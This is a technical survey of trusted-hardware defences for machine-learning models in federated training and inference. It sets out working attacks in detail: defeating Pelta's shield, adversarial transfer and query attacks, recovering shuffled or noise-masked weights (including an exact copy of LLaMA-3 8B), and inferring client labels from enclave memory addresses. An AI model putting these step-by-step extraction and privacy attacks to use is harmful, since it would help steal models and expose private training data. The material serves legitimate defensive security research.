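*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making gradients unavailable or misleading. The paper's attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other, and each attack stayed within the limits on the attacker that the defence's designers had set.

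One of their methods, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), applies directly to Pelta. When a layer f has no usable derivative, the attacker finds a similar function g that has one, then runs f in the forward pass and uses the derivative of g in the backward pass. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually still points in a useful direction, as in the second row of the two-pixel table. Using g in both passes works far less well or not at all. A client under Pelta can use the real f in the forward pass because the enclave will run the hidden layer on any image the client supplies.

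Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence has merely broken the attack. One is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which should not happen if the gradient is sound. Pelta's results on CIFAR-10 show this sign. The shielded ViT-B/16 kept 91.2% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, and 96.2% under PGD, which took twenty steps. For ResNet-56 the figures were 75.6% and 81.3%. PGD was evidently following a poor gradient, so the high scores are little evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker with a better one.

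Queyrut and colleagues give two reasons why BPDA would be hard to use. The attacker has limited time and a limited number of runs before the next round makes the model obsolete. The attacker also knows nothing about the hidden weights, so would have to train an approximation, which takes more resources as the shield grows.

The attacker is short of time only during training. Pelta is also meant to run once the finished model is on users' devices, when the attacker can take as long as they like. Even during training, each new round changes the weights only a little, so an image that fooled the last version may well fool the next.

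The attacker may be able to learn the hidden weights without training anything. Under Pelta, the client chooses the image, and the enclave has to return the output of the last shielded operation so that the exposed layers can run. In the two-pixel example, the input (1, 0) produces the output (2, 1), which is the first column of W, and (0, 1) produces (−1, 3), which is the second. If the layer adds a hidden constant, the attacker can learn it by feeding in (0, 0), then subtract it from the other outputs. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), a design for encrypting part of a model, warns that anyone who sees both the input and the output of a layer can solve for its weights.

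The ViT shield has this form. Queyrut and colleagues hide two learned steps so that an attacker cannot work back to either with certainty, but the second step only adds constants. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, all multiplied by the same table. A black image reveals the constants. Each further image can test a different value in every patch, so four more images cover all 768. Five runs would give the attacker the whole hidden table, up to rounding, and with it the exact input gradient. The BiT shield is open to the same method because its convolution is also linear. The ReLU in the ResNet shield hides negative outputs, so the attacker would need more runs. Queyrut and colleagues did not test this attack, and no independent test of Pelta seems to have appeared since 2023.

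Hiding more layers would make the calculation harder, but the next block of ViT-L/16 has about 12.6 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up 50 MB, which is more memory than TrustZone has on the devices Pelta was designed for. A side channel that revealed the first layer's weights would also defeat the shield, and the layers BarraCUDA recovered from unprotected GPUs were first layers.

Many federated projects fine-tune a public model, which gives the attacker an even easier start. The attacker can use the public version of the first layer as the slightly wrong matrix. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the defender train new first layers, although the later layers learned to work with the old ones and might need retraining.

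The 2020 encryption study also tested a trained substitute, which Pelta's experiments did not. The attacker kept the visible weights, replaced the hidden ones with random numbers and trained only those, using the target's answers to 40,000 images generated from an initial 5,000. When half or more of the weights in most layers were hidden, adversarial examples from this substitute fooled the target no more often than those from a substitute trained from scratch, about 20% of the time. The success rate rose rapidly when less than 40% was hidden. Pelta hides only 1.34% of ViT-L/16 and 0.0045% of the smaller BiT model. The thresholds may not apply to Pelta, because it hides only the first operations while the encryption study hid the largest weights throughout the network, but hiding so few weights leaves the attacker very little to learn.

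### Moving the whole model into the enclave

An attacker who sees no intermediate values can neither solve for the first layer nor use the error term. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping every layer inside the trusted environment, because any layer left outside gives attackers information they can use. They ran complete vision Transformers inside TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia board for robots and vehicles.

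To make the model small and fast enough for the enclave, Wilson and colleagues replace each table of weights with the product of two thinner tables. Multiplying an input by a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes a million multiplications, while using tables of 1,000 by 100 and 100 by 1,000 takes 200,000. They disturb one layer at a time to see how much accuracy the model loses, then give the more sensitive layers wider tables. They also use processor instructions that handle four numbers at once. For single images, some configurations matched the speed of the board's GPU, which the enclave cannot use safely. The GPU is faster when it can process several images together.

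TEE-X handles only predictions, so it would protect a trained model but not a federated client that is still training one. Wilson and colleagues also leave side channels out of scope. Even a perfect enclave has to return a prediction to the user, and some attacks need only that.

### Attacks that do not need the target's gradient

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers transfer from public models a more realistic threat than attacks with full access to the target model. If a federated model began as a public one, the public version is an obvious choice for computing the examples.

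*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this case. The attacker downloads a public ViT and alters an image until the model's internal representation of it no longer resembles the original image's. The attacker then sends the altered image to a version of the model that someone else has fine-tuned for another task, without knowing anything about the fine-tuning or needing the target's gradient. Across ten data sets and three kinds of pretraining, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against medium-sized models with all their weights fine-tuned, and 95% of the time when the owner had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also starts from a public model, but has the harder goal of making the target give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

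The attacker can also use an unrelated model to compute adversarial examples. Queyrut and colleagues cite earlier findings that these rarely transfer between Transformers and convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them computed on a ResNet-50, and found that transfer depends on the attack method. I-FGSM, a basic iterative form of FGSM, seldom fooled a ViT. The best method, OPS, computes gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and the model, and fooled the ViT nine times out of ten.

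Query attacks use only the target's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes two well-known ones, ZOO and the Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, as Coqueret and colleagues did with their microcontroller. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a full estimate would take about 301,000 runs. The Square Attack needs far fewer because it changes random square regions and keeps the changes that help. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues showed that 800 queries were enough to train a substitute model. Adversarial examples made with such substitutes fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. A federated client has an advantage over these remote users because it queries a copy of the model on its own device, where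 no operator can count or block the queries.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared 13 transfer and query attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks could change brightness by at most 4 levels, a quarter of the limit in Pelta's ImageNet tests. The table shows some of the results alongside those of Zheng and Wang and their colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Target | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Success rate |
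|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Transfer Attack | The public model behind the target | ViT-Large fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.5% |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | The public model behind the target | ViT-Large fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 10 | 92.0% |
| I-FGSM | An unrelated ResNet-50 | ViT on ImageNet images | 16 | 7.5% |
| OPS | An unrelated ResNet-50 | ViT on ImageNet images | 16 | 90.6% |
| LGV | Variants of a similar network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4 | 90.1% |
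| TREMBA | Four other networks, plus queries | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4 | 89.6% |
| Square Attack | Queries only | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4 | 79.0% |

The best attack in Pelta's own tests fooled the shielded ViT-L/16 on 9.4% of CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8 levels. This rate is not strictly comparable with the 71.5% reported by Zheng and colleagues, who allowed slightly larger changes and counted every error on the test set, including images the model would have got wrong anyway. These differences cannot explain the gap, because a fine-tuned ViT-Large makes few mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

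Pelta would not have stopped any of the attacks in the table, because none of them reads the target's weights or gradients. Training the model on adversarial examples did stop most of them. In the comparison by Djilani and colleagues, all 13 attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained this way.

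## Dividing a model between an enclave and a GPU

Running a whole model in a CPU enclave hides every intermediate value, but it can be more than 50 times slower than running the model on a GPU. On a desktop computer with SGX, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.55 images per second for VGG16 inside the enclave and 103 on an ordinary graphics card. Some server GPUs now have their own TEE, which removes much of the need to split a model, but they are expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer card without a TEE.

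Designers keep part of the work in the enclave and send the rest to a GPU that the attacker may control. Linear operations (matrix products and convolutions) take up nearly all of a network's running time. In VGG16, activation functions and other non-linear steps account for about 1.5% of the computation. One family of designs, which includes DarkneTZ and GradSec, runs some layers outside the enclave without disguising their inputs or weights. The other family keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave and disguises the inputs or weights of the linear layers before the GPU processes them.

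### Masking the input with noise

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, introduced the noise method. For a linear layer with weights W and a secret input x, it has four steps:

1. Before any input arrives, the enclave chooses random noise r and computes Wr.
2. When x arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
4. The enclave subtracts Wr to get Wx, applies the activation function and starts again with new noise for the next layer.

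The enclave rounds all values to whole numbers and works modulo a prime, so x + r looks random whatever x is. For example, take the prime 101, W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], x = (4, 7) and r = (60, 90). The enclave has already computed Wr = (8, 27). It sends x + r = (64, 97) to the GPU, gets back (23, 52) and subtracts Wr to get Wx = (15, 25).

The GPU might return a wrong answer, so the enclave also checks the result with Freivalds' algorithm. The enclave keeps a secret random vector s and precomputes sW. With s = (1, 2), sW is (4, 7). The correct output (15, 25) gives 1 × 15 + 2 × 25 = 65, and the input (4, 7) gives 4 × 4 + 7 × 7 = 65. If the GPU had returned (16, 25), the first sum would be 66 and the enclave would detect the error. The check needs only a few multiplications per input and output value, far fewer than the full product.

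Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on a desktop processor with SGX and an untrusted GPU. With both masking and checking, it was 4 to 11 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave, and rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. These speeds exclude the time taken to prepare the noise. The GPU has access to all the weights, so Slalom protects the person who supplies the input but not the owner of the model.

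The enclave must use each r only once. If it masked a second input, (5, 7), with the same noise, it would send (65, 97). The GPU could subtract the first message from the second, revealing that the first value had risen by 1 and the second had not changed. If the inputs were frames from a security camera, these differences would show what had moved between them.

### Why training is harder

Training changes W at every step, which makes the precomputed Wr useless. Suppose the top-left weight in the example rises from 2 to 3. The GPU's first output becomes 87, and subtracting the old correction, 8, leaves 79 instead of the correct answer, 19. The enclave could compute the new Wr, but this takes as much work as computing Wx, so sending the layer to the GPU would save nothing. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. They added that the weights vary too much in size during training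 for their simple rounding scheme.

*DarKnight*, a design for training, avoids precomputed corrections. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021) explains that the enclave mixes K inputs with one random vector to make K + 1 coded inputs, and gives each GPU at most one of them. In the simplest case, one GPU might receive x + r and another x + 2r. Doubling the first GPU's result and subtracting the second's gives Wx, even as W changes during training. The enclave's memory typically limits K to between four and eight images. The GPUs must not pool their inputs, because anyone who knew the mixing coefficients could then recover x by the same subtraction.

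This approach hides the inputs but not the gradients. According to *DarKnight* (2020), the weights stay outside the enclave, so the enclave has to send out the weight gradient to update them. The GPU also computes the error terms. An attacker who controls the GPU could therefore try to reconstruct the training images by gradient inversion. Encrypting the gradient would not help, because the attacker can subtract successive versions of the weights to recover it.

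Adding noise does not easily hide the gradient computation either. The parameter gradient is δAᵀ, the product of an error term and a layer input, and both are secret and new at every step. If the enclave adds noise s to δ and r to A, the GPU returns

(δ + s)(A + r)ᵀ = δAᵀ + δrᵀ + sAᵀ + srᵀ

The enclave can precompute the last term but not the two middle terms, each of which takes as much work to compute as the gradient itself.

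*3LegRace* (2021) offers weaker protection in exchange for speed. It splits each layer's data into a simple approximation, which the enclave processes, and a remainder, which goes to the GPU with a little noise added. Training was up to 7.6 times as fast as in the enclave alone. The protection depends on how little information the remainder contains, whereas Slalom's masks hide the input completely.

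### Disguising the weights

A company that installs its model on customers' devices usually wants to hide the weights from the GPU. Most designs do this by shuffling the neurons of each layer, multiplying each neuron's weights by a secret number, or both. The GPU computes with the disguised weights, and the enclave then restores the correct order and scale of the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, rescaling the outputs takes about a thousand divisions, while computing them takes a million multiplications. SOTER multiplies a whole layer by one secret number, TransLinkGuard shuffles the neurons, and ShadowNet both shuffles and scales them and adds a mask.

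Researchers have since broken designs of both families. All their attacks would work even if the enclave itself had no flaws or side channels.

### Filling in the hidden part from a public model

Most private models begin as public ones, which their owners then train on private data. The method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier for membership inference, also lets an attacker steal a model by filling in its hidden layers from the public original. The table shows how accurate the stolen copies were.

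| Design | What the enclave protects | Stolen ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; it scales the rest | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU layers; it disguises the convolutions | 78.5% | 4.28 |
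| Full shielding | Everything | 15.4% | 1 |

None of the five designs protected the model nearly as well as full shielding. The attacker used the public model to undo most of ShadowNet's disguise and recovered 95% of the hidden weights. The ratios in the last column are large partly because the attacker could make very few queries, which made full shielding look especially strong.

Shielding more layers helps, but it removes most of the speed advantage. To match full shielding against theft, designs that protect the last layers had to keep an average of 82% of the arithmetic in the enclave, and the other designs needed 91–95%. Membership inference was easier to stop, requiring 17% of the arithmetic when the last layers were protected, although the right amount varied between models.

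### Matching shuffled weights to public ones

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a general weakness in shuffling and scaling. Scaling changes the length of a neuron's weight vector and shuffling changes its position among the neurons, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction either. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, a fine-tuned neuron was on average 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest neuron.

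Suppose a public layer has two neurons with weights (3, 4) and (1, 0), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (1, 0.1). The owner halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the GPU sees (2, 0.2) and (1.55, 2). The attacker can detect the swap because (2, 0.2) points in almost the same direction as (1, 0), and (1.55, 2) in almost the same direction as (3, 4). Shrinking (2, 0.2) to the length of (1, 0) then gives about (0.995, 0.0995), very close to the private weights (1, 0.1). The attacker corrects the remaining errors by training briefly on a few of the model's answers.

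Wang and colleagues tested this on five disguises and four Transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They recovered more than 99% of the neurons' positions. The stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made against full shielding, compared with 1.70 times with no protection. An attacker who started training from the disguised weights did no better than guessing, which helps explain why the designs had looked safe in their designers' tests. The attack needs the public original, so it would not work on a model trained from scratch.

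### Solving for reused noise

The attack published in February 2026 does not need a public model. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied a shortcut for producing noise with less computation. The enclave stores a small number of secret noise vectors, often ten, with their precomputed corrections. For each input, it combines the vectors in new random proportions and combines their corrections in the same proportions. The noise changes with each input but is always a combination of the same stored vectors.

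A small example shows how this defeats a design that masks a layer's input and then shuffles it. Suppose the enclave has only one secret vector, which becomes (1, 2, 2) after shuffling. The attacker controls the GPU and can give the enclave any values to mask. They first submit zeros and get back only noise, such as (3, 6, 6), which reveals the direction (1, 2, 2). Next they submit (1, 0, 0) and get back (4, 8, 9). Only subtracting 1 from the third entry leaves a multiple of (1, 2, 2), namely (4, 8, 8), so the shuffle moved the first entry to third place. Repeating this for every entry reveals the whole shuffle, which lets the attacker put the weights back in order.

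With ten noise vectors, the attack needs at least ten answers to the zero input, and it always succeeds once it has them. Recovering one shuffle took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes in LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 32 layers, and about 101 minutes in the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The recovered 8B model was an exact copy, and it ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Storing more noise vectors slowed the attack but did not stop it, and neither did using a random selection of them each time.

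Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the protocols. Their version of TransLinkGuard reused noise because they assumed a designer would do so to make it fast enough. SOTER itself reuses secret vectors in the test inputs it hides among real ones to catch a dishonest GPU. By watching the traffic, the attacker could learn to recognise these test inputs, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

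Generating fresh noise during each query would stop the attack, but it was 37 to 55 times slower when measured. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.61.

### Repairs and their costs

TEESlice, the fix by Zhang and colleagues, chooses what to hide before training begins. It keeps the public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces called slices, which contain all the private information. It starts with many slices and removes the least important ones as long as the model stays within 1% of its target accuracy. The enclave runs the slices and the non-linear steps, and the GPU runs the public layers on inputs masked as in Slalom.

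Copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully shielded model, and membership inference did no better than guessing. The enclave performed 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. The models ran about 18 times as fast as under full shielding, but still more slowly than on an unprotected GPU. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36% of the time, and the GPU's work took less than 3%. Accuracy fell by 0.34% on average, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%. TEESlice also cannot protect an existing private model unless the owner retrains it.

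ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues designed to resist their own attack, can disguise an existing model. It scales each neuron's weights and adds a multiple of a secret vector v, which changes their direction. For example, with v = (5, −2), the neuron (3, 4) might become 2 × (3, 4) + 3 × (5, −2) = (21, 2). For the input x = (1, 2), the GPU returns 25. The enclave computes v·x, which is 1, then subtracts three times this from 25 and halves the result to get 11, the correct output. The enclave needs to compute v·x only once for the whole layer.

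With ArrowCloak, the stolen copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as under full shielding. ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as full shielding and took 42–50% longer than Slalom, which does not hide weights. Wang and colleagues argue that undoing the disguise is as hard as learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is intractable. But they tested ArrowCloak only against their own attack. All the neurons in a layer share the component v, which an attacker might look for much as Saini and colleagues looked for reused noise.

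*LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) hides the weights under masks built from much smaller tables, so the masks take little computation to remove. It reports a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94 and an average delay of 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times for full shielding. *Amulet* (2025) reduces the exchanges with the enclave to two per prediction and claims provable security for the whole model. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

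To avoid reusing noise, a system can prepare a large supply in advance and use each piece once. *SpliTEE* (2026) stores such a supply in a "noise bank" and combines it with differential privacy. Predictions become faster because the trusted hardware computes the corrections in advance, but each correction still requires a full multiplication. A device that used up its supply would have to wait for more. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send new noise, but the device would then depend on a network connection.

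### Consequences for gradients

The three attacks recovered weights, identified training examples or defeated integrity checks in models that were making predictions. None targeted gradients during training, but the arithmetic of backpropagation suggests that shuffling and scaling would protect gradients even less than they protect weights.

If the disguise stays the same between two training steps, subtracting the disguised weights gives the gradient in the same disguise. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the input (3, −1) produced the weight gradient (0.6, −0.2) for one neuron. A disguise that doubles this gradient and moves it to another place in the list gives (1.2, −0.4), which is still a multiple of the input. For a single example, the attacker can therefore recover the input up to scale without undoing the shuffle. ArrowCloak's added vector would complicate this, but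 nobody appears to have tested it during training.

TEESlice's approach seems more promising for training because the large public layers never change. The enclave could prepare Wr for the forward pass and a second correction, Wᵀs, for the backward pass, where s is the noise that masks the error term. The GPU would not need to compute gradients for these fixed layers. The slices, or the small LoRA tables that Li and colleagues propose for language models, would train entirely inside the enclave. This would close the leak in LoRA training described earlier, because the layer inputs and error terms would leave the enclave only under fresh masks.

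TEESlice's published tests cover only predictions, so the computational overhead of training with such a system is unknown. Each training example would use up two sets of noise at each public layer. To prepare that noise, the trusted hardware would have to do about as much arithmetic as it would to run those layers forwards and backwards itself.

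## Combining clients' gradients inside a server enclave

Even a client that protects its own training well must send an update to a server, whose operator could try gradient inversion on that update. Several designs therefore combine the clients' updates inside an enclave on the server, so that the operator should see only the combined model.

In OLIVE, Kato and colleagues organise training as follows:

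1. Each client checks the enclave by remote attestation and agrees on a key with it, or refuses to take part.
2. At the start of a round, the enclave picks some of the clients at random.
3. Each chosen client trains on its own data, encrypts its update and sends it.
4. The enclave rejects updates from clients it did not pick, decrypts the others and averages them.
5. Only the average leaves the enclave. Ordinary server software adds it to the global model.

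Kato and colleagues suggest that the enclave also sign the combined model, so that clients can detect if the server alters the weights, as it does in ARES. The first model would need a separate check, because no enclave computed it.

An average protects a client only if the other clients are real. An operator could invent 99 clients that all send zeros, then multiply the average by 100 to get the one real update. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) call this a Sybil attack in *Confidential Federated Computations*. In their design for Google, the enclave limits each client's influence and adds random noise before it releases a result.

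### Advantages over cryptographic aggregation

With pairwise masks, a client that disconnects leaves its mask in the sum. In an enclave design, clients do not depend on each other, so the enclave can leave out a client that disconnects. This matters in practice because up to 10% of clients dropped out of Meta's federated training system in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021).

Independent clients also make asynchronous training easier. In synchronous training, the server waits for a whole group to finish. Huba and colleagues found that an average round with 1,000 clients took 21 times as long as an average client's training. Their asynchronous system changes the model whenever enough client updates have arrived, for example 100. It gives less weight to updates that began from an older version of the model. If the model has changed s times since the client started, the update's weight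 is 1/√(1 + s), so an update three versions old gets half the weight of a current one.

Huba and colleagues tested asynchronous training on a next-word prediction model, using a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. It was up to five times as fast as synchronous training and needed about an eighth of the communication. The synchronous system already discarded updates from the slowest phones, which often held the most training data. In one run, asynchronous training was 4.3 times as fast, and they attributed about half of the gain to updating the model more often and the rest to avoiding the bias caused by discarding those updates. The enclave keeps individual updates secret without making the phones wait for each other.

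The Papaya enclave never receives the clients' updates, because copying 1,000 updates of 20 MB each into it would take about 6.5 seconds. Instead, each client adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to the ordinary server. The client sends the enclave only a 16-byte seed, from which the enclave can regenerate the mask. Suppose two clients have updates 4 and 9 and choose the masks 30 and 50. The server receives 34 and 59, which total 93. The enclave releases the sum of the masks, 80, and the server subtracts it to get 13, the sum of the updates. If a client disconnects, the server and enclave omit its masked update and mask from their sums.

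An attacker who extracted a client's seed from this enclave could unmask that client's update, since the operator already holds the masked version. The enclave also cannot check whether updates are malicious, because it never receives them.

An enclave that receives the full updates can make such checks, for instance by rejecting an update a thousand times larger than the others. *Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) spreads this work over several SGX enclaves and records the results on a blockchain. Because the enclaves compute on unencrypted updates, they can run existing defences against malicious clients unchanged. Voltran was almost 200 times as fast as a scheme based on secure multi-party computation. Wang, Cai and colleagues did not design it to withstand side channels, but suggest adding defences from other research.

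Cryptographic methods, like enclaves, can now let each phone submit its data in a single message. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a Google protocol that does this. Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online through several rounds, which limited the protocols' use.

### How memory addresses reveal the largest entries

To save bandwidth, clients often send only part of an update. In top-k sparsification, a client sends the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with each entry's index (its position in the model). This reduces communication by one to three orders of magnitude.

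Kato and colleagues found that sending gradients as pairs of an index and a value creates a side channel. The enclave keeps a running total for every entry of the model and adds each value to the total at its index. Encryption hides the values in memory but not the addresses that the enclave uses. If a model has ten entries and two clients each send their two largest gradient values, someone who can see those addresses can learn which entries the clients sent.

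| Client | Pairs inside the encrypted update | Totals the enclave accesses |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.8) and (7, −0.5) | 3, then 7 |
| B | (2, 0.4) and (7, 0.9) | 2, then 7 |

An attacker who watches the memory addresses sees 3, 7, 2, 7. The enclave processes one client at a time, so the attacker learns that client A's largest entries were at positions 3 and 7 and client B's were at positions 2 and 7.

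The published average can then reveal some of the values. The average for entry 3 is 0.4, and only A contributed to it, so A's value must be 0.8. By the same reasoning, B's value for entry 2 is 0.4. Only entry 7 combines values from both clients. Kato and colleagues did not test this extension of the leak, and noise added before release would make the recovered values less exact. But Kato and colleagues cite evidence that different clients' largest entries overlap very little, in which case many entries could have a single contributor.

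The leak does not occur if clients send every entry, because the enclave then accesses totals 1 to 10 in order for each client, whatever the values are. A designer with a small model could therefore avoid the problem by having clients send complete updates. The leak is also harmless if clients choose the entries at random, because their positions then do not depend on the training data. Packing the positions into a more compact format does not help, because the enclave still has to add each value to the right total.

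### Inferring labels from the positions

Kato and colleagues used the positions to infer which labels appeared in a client's training data. In a medical project, these might be diagnoses. Their attacker runs the server, and so has the global model from every round, and also has some labelled test data.

For each label, the attacker computes the gradient of the global model on test examples with that label, notes the positions of its largest entries, and compares them with the positions the client sent. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the client sent positions {3, 7}, and the test pictures give {3, 7} for cats and {3, 8} for dogs. The similarity is 1 for cats and 1/3 for dogs, so the attacker concludes that the client probably has pictures of cats. Kato and colleagues also trained neural networks to make the comparison.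 These worked better than Jaccard similarity on handwritten digits and about as well on the other data.

The main test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, and a convolutional network with 201,588 parameters. Each client had images from only two classes and sent the top 1.25% of its gradient entries, or about 2,520. The attack inferred the clients' labels with about 90% accuracy or better. It almost always succeeded when clients sent only 0.3% of entries but did poorly when they sent 10%. Stronger compression leaks more because the few remaining entries are more specific to the labels.

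On handwritten digits, the attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only ten test examples per label as with the full test set of 10,000. Processors move memory in 64-byte blocks called cache lines, each holding 16 four-byte entries. The attack was only slightly less accurate when the attacker could see which line the enclave accessed but not which entry.

In these experiments, the attacker received the positions directly instead of capturing them from a running enclave, so the results do not include measurement errors. Clients with two labels out of 100 are also easy targets, and the attack recovered the complete set less often when clients had more labels.

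### Making the memory accesses independent of the data

The remedy is an oblivious algorithm, whose sequence of memory accesses does not depend on its data. Formally, let Accesses(I) be the sequence of accesses for an input I, which may involve some randomness. The algorithm is δ-statistically oblivious if, for any two inputs I and I′ of equal length,

distance(Accesses(I), Accesses(I′)) ≤ δ

The statistical distance is 0 when the two sequences have the same probability distribution and 1 when they have no possible values in common. Ordinary aggregation of top-k updates has a distance of 1, because different lists of positions always produce different sequences. A fully oblivious algorithm has a negligible δ.

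The definition covers only inputs of equal length, so an algorithm that meets it can still reveal how many pairs a client sends. This is harmless if every client sends the same number. If clients send every entry above some threshold, the number could reveal information about their gradients.

The simplest oblivious method goes through all the totals for every pair it receives. For the pair (3, 0.8), the enclave reads and rewrites all ten totals but changes only the third. For each total, the program puts the old and new values in registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. A conditional move instruction keeps the new value if the index matches and the old one otherwise, so the instructions and addresses are the same in either case. With an ordinary "if" statement, the processor would run different instructions for the third total, and an attacker might notice.

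For n clients that each send k pairs for a model with d entries, this takes n × k × d steps. The small example needs 40 steps. With 100 clients, each sending 10,000 pairs for a million-entry model, it takes a trillion. Treating each cache line as a unit divides the number of steps by 16, but it is safe only if the attacker cannot tell which entry within a line is being accessed.

Kato and colleagues designed a faster method based on sorting. In the ten-entry example, it works like this:

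1. The enclave adds a pair with value zero for every position, from (1, 0) to (10, 0). With the clients' four pairs, this makes 14.
2. It sorts the pairs by index. Position 7 now has three neighbouring pairs: (7, 0), (7, −0.5) and (7, 0.9).
3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbours with the same index. The last pair of each group holds the total, here (7, 0.4), and the others become dummies with a very large index.
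4. It sorts the list again, which moves the four dummies to the end.
5. It returns the first ten pairs, which are the totals for positions 1 to 10.

The zero pairs ensure that every position appears at least once. Both sorts use a bitonic sorting network, which compares the same places in the list in the same order, whatever they contain. Conditional moves swap pairs when needed and, in step 3, hide where one group ends and the next begins. If those boundaries were visible, an attacker could count how many clients sent each position.

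The number of steps now grows in proportion to (nk + d) log²(nk + d). For the million-entry model, this is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion. In tests with 100 clients sending 1% of their entries, aggregation took a few seconds for a model of about a million parameters. The method was more than ten times as fast as one based on PathORAM, a general technique that hides memory accesses by continually moving data. The sorting method does not change the result, so it does not affect the model's accuracy.

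Sorting is slow when the list is too large for the processor's fast memory. In a test with thousands of clients, Kato and colleagues reduced the time from 290 seconds to about 10 by processing the clients in groups of about 100. They also considered adding a random number of dummy pairs to hide the positions partly, but concluded that this would need so many dummies that hiding the positions completely would be more efficient.

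An oblivious algorithm does not protect against processor flaws that let an attacker read the enclave's memory directly. Kato and colleagues leave those flaws for the manufacturer to fix through updates.

### SecureBoost and the order of records

Information can also leak between participants. In SecureBoost, a system from the Chinese bank WeBank, companies that hold different facts about the same people train decision trees together. One company, the active party, has the labels, such as who failed to repay a loan. A passive party might have the same people's ages.

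The active party computes a gradient for each person, here the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's current prediction for that person. It sends these gradients to the passive party under homomorphic encryption, which allows addition without decryption. The passive party tries every way of splitting the people by age and returns the encrypted sum of the gradients on each side. The active party decrypts the sums and picks the best split.

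Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020), in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, showed that these sums reveal the order of the records. Suppose three people are 20, 30 and 15 years old and their gradients are −1, 0.6 and 0.2. Splitting the youngest from the rest gives sums of 0.2 and −0.4, so the active party knows that the third person is alone on the younger side. The next split gives −0.8 and 0.6, which puts the second person alone on the older side and so reveals the order of all three ages to the active party.

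An attacker who knows roughly how ages and salaries are distributed, for example from census data, can turn the order into estimates. On a data set of 150,000 people, Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos guessed 78% of ages to within two years and 81% of salaries to within $1,000.

The proposed fix is to compare the splits inside enclaves and reveal only the best one. Every party has an enclave in one version, and only the active party has one in the other. In the second version, the active party adds a random number to each gradient before sending it, and its enclave later subtracts these numbers from the sums. The table shows training times for 100,000 records and two parties, excluding the time to send data and set up secure connections.

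| Method | Computing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBoost | 1,697 seconds | 307 MB |
| Enclave at every party | 314 seconds | 9 MB |
| Enclave at the active party only | 323 seconds | 33 MB |

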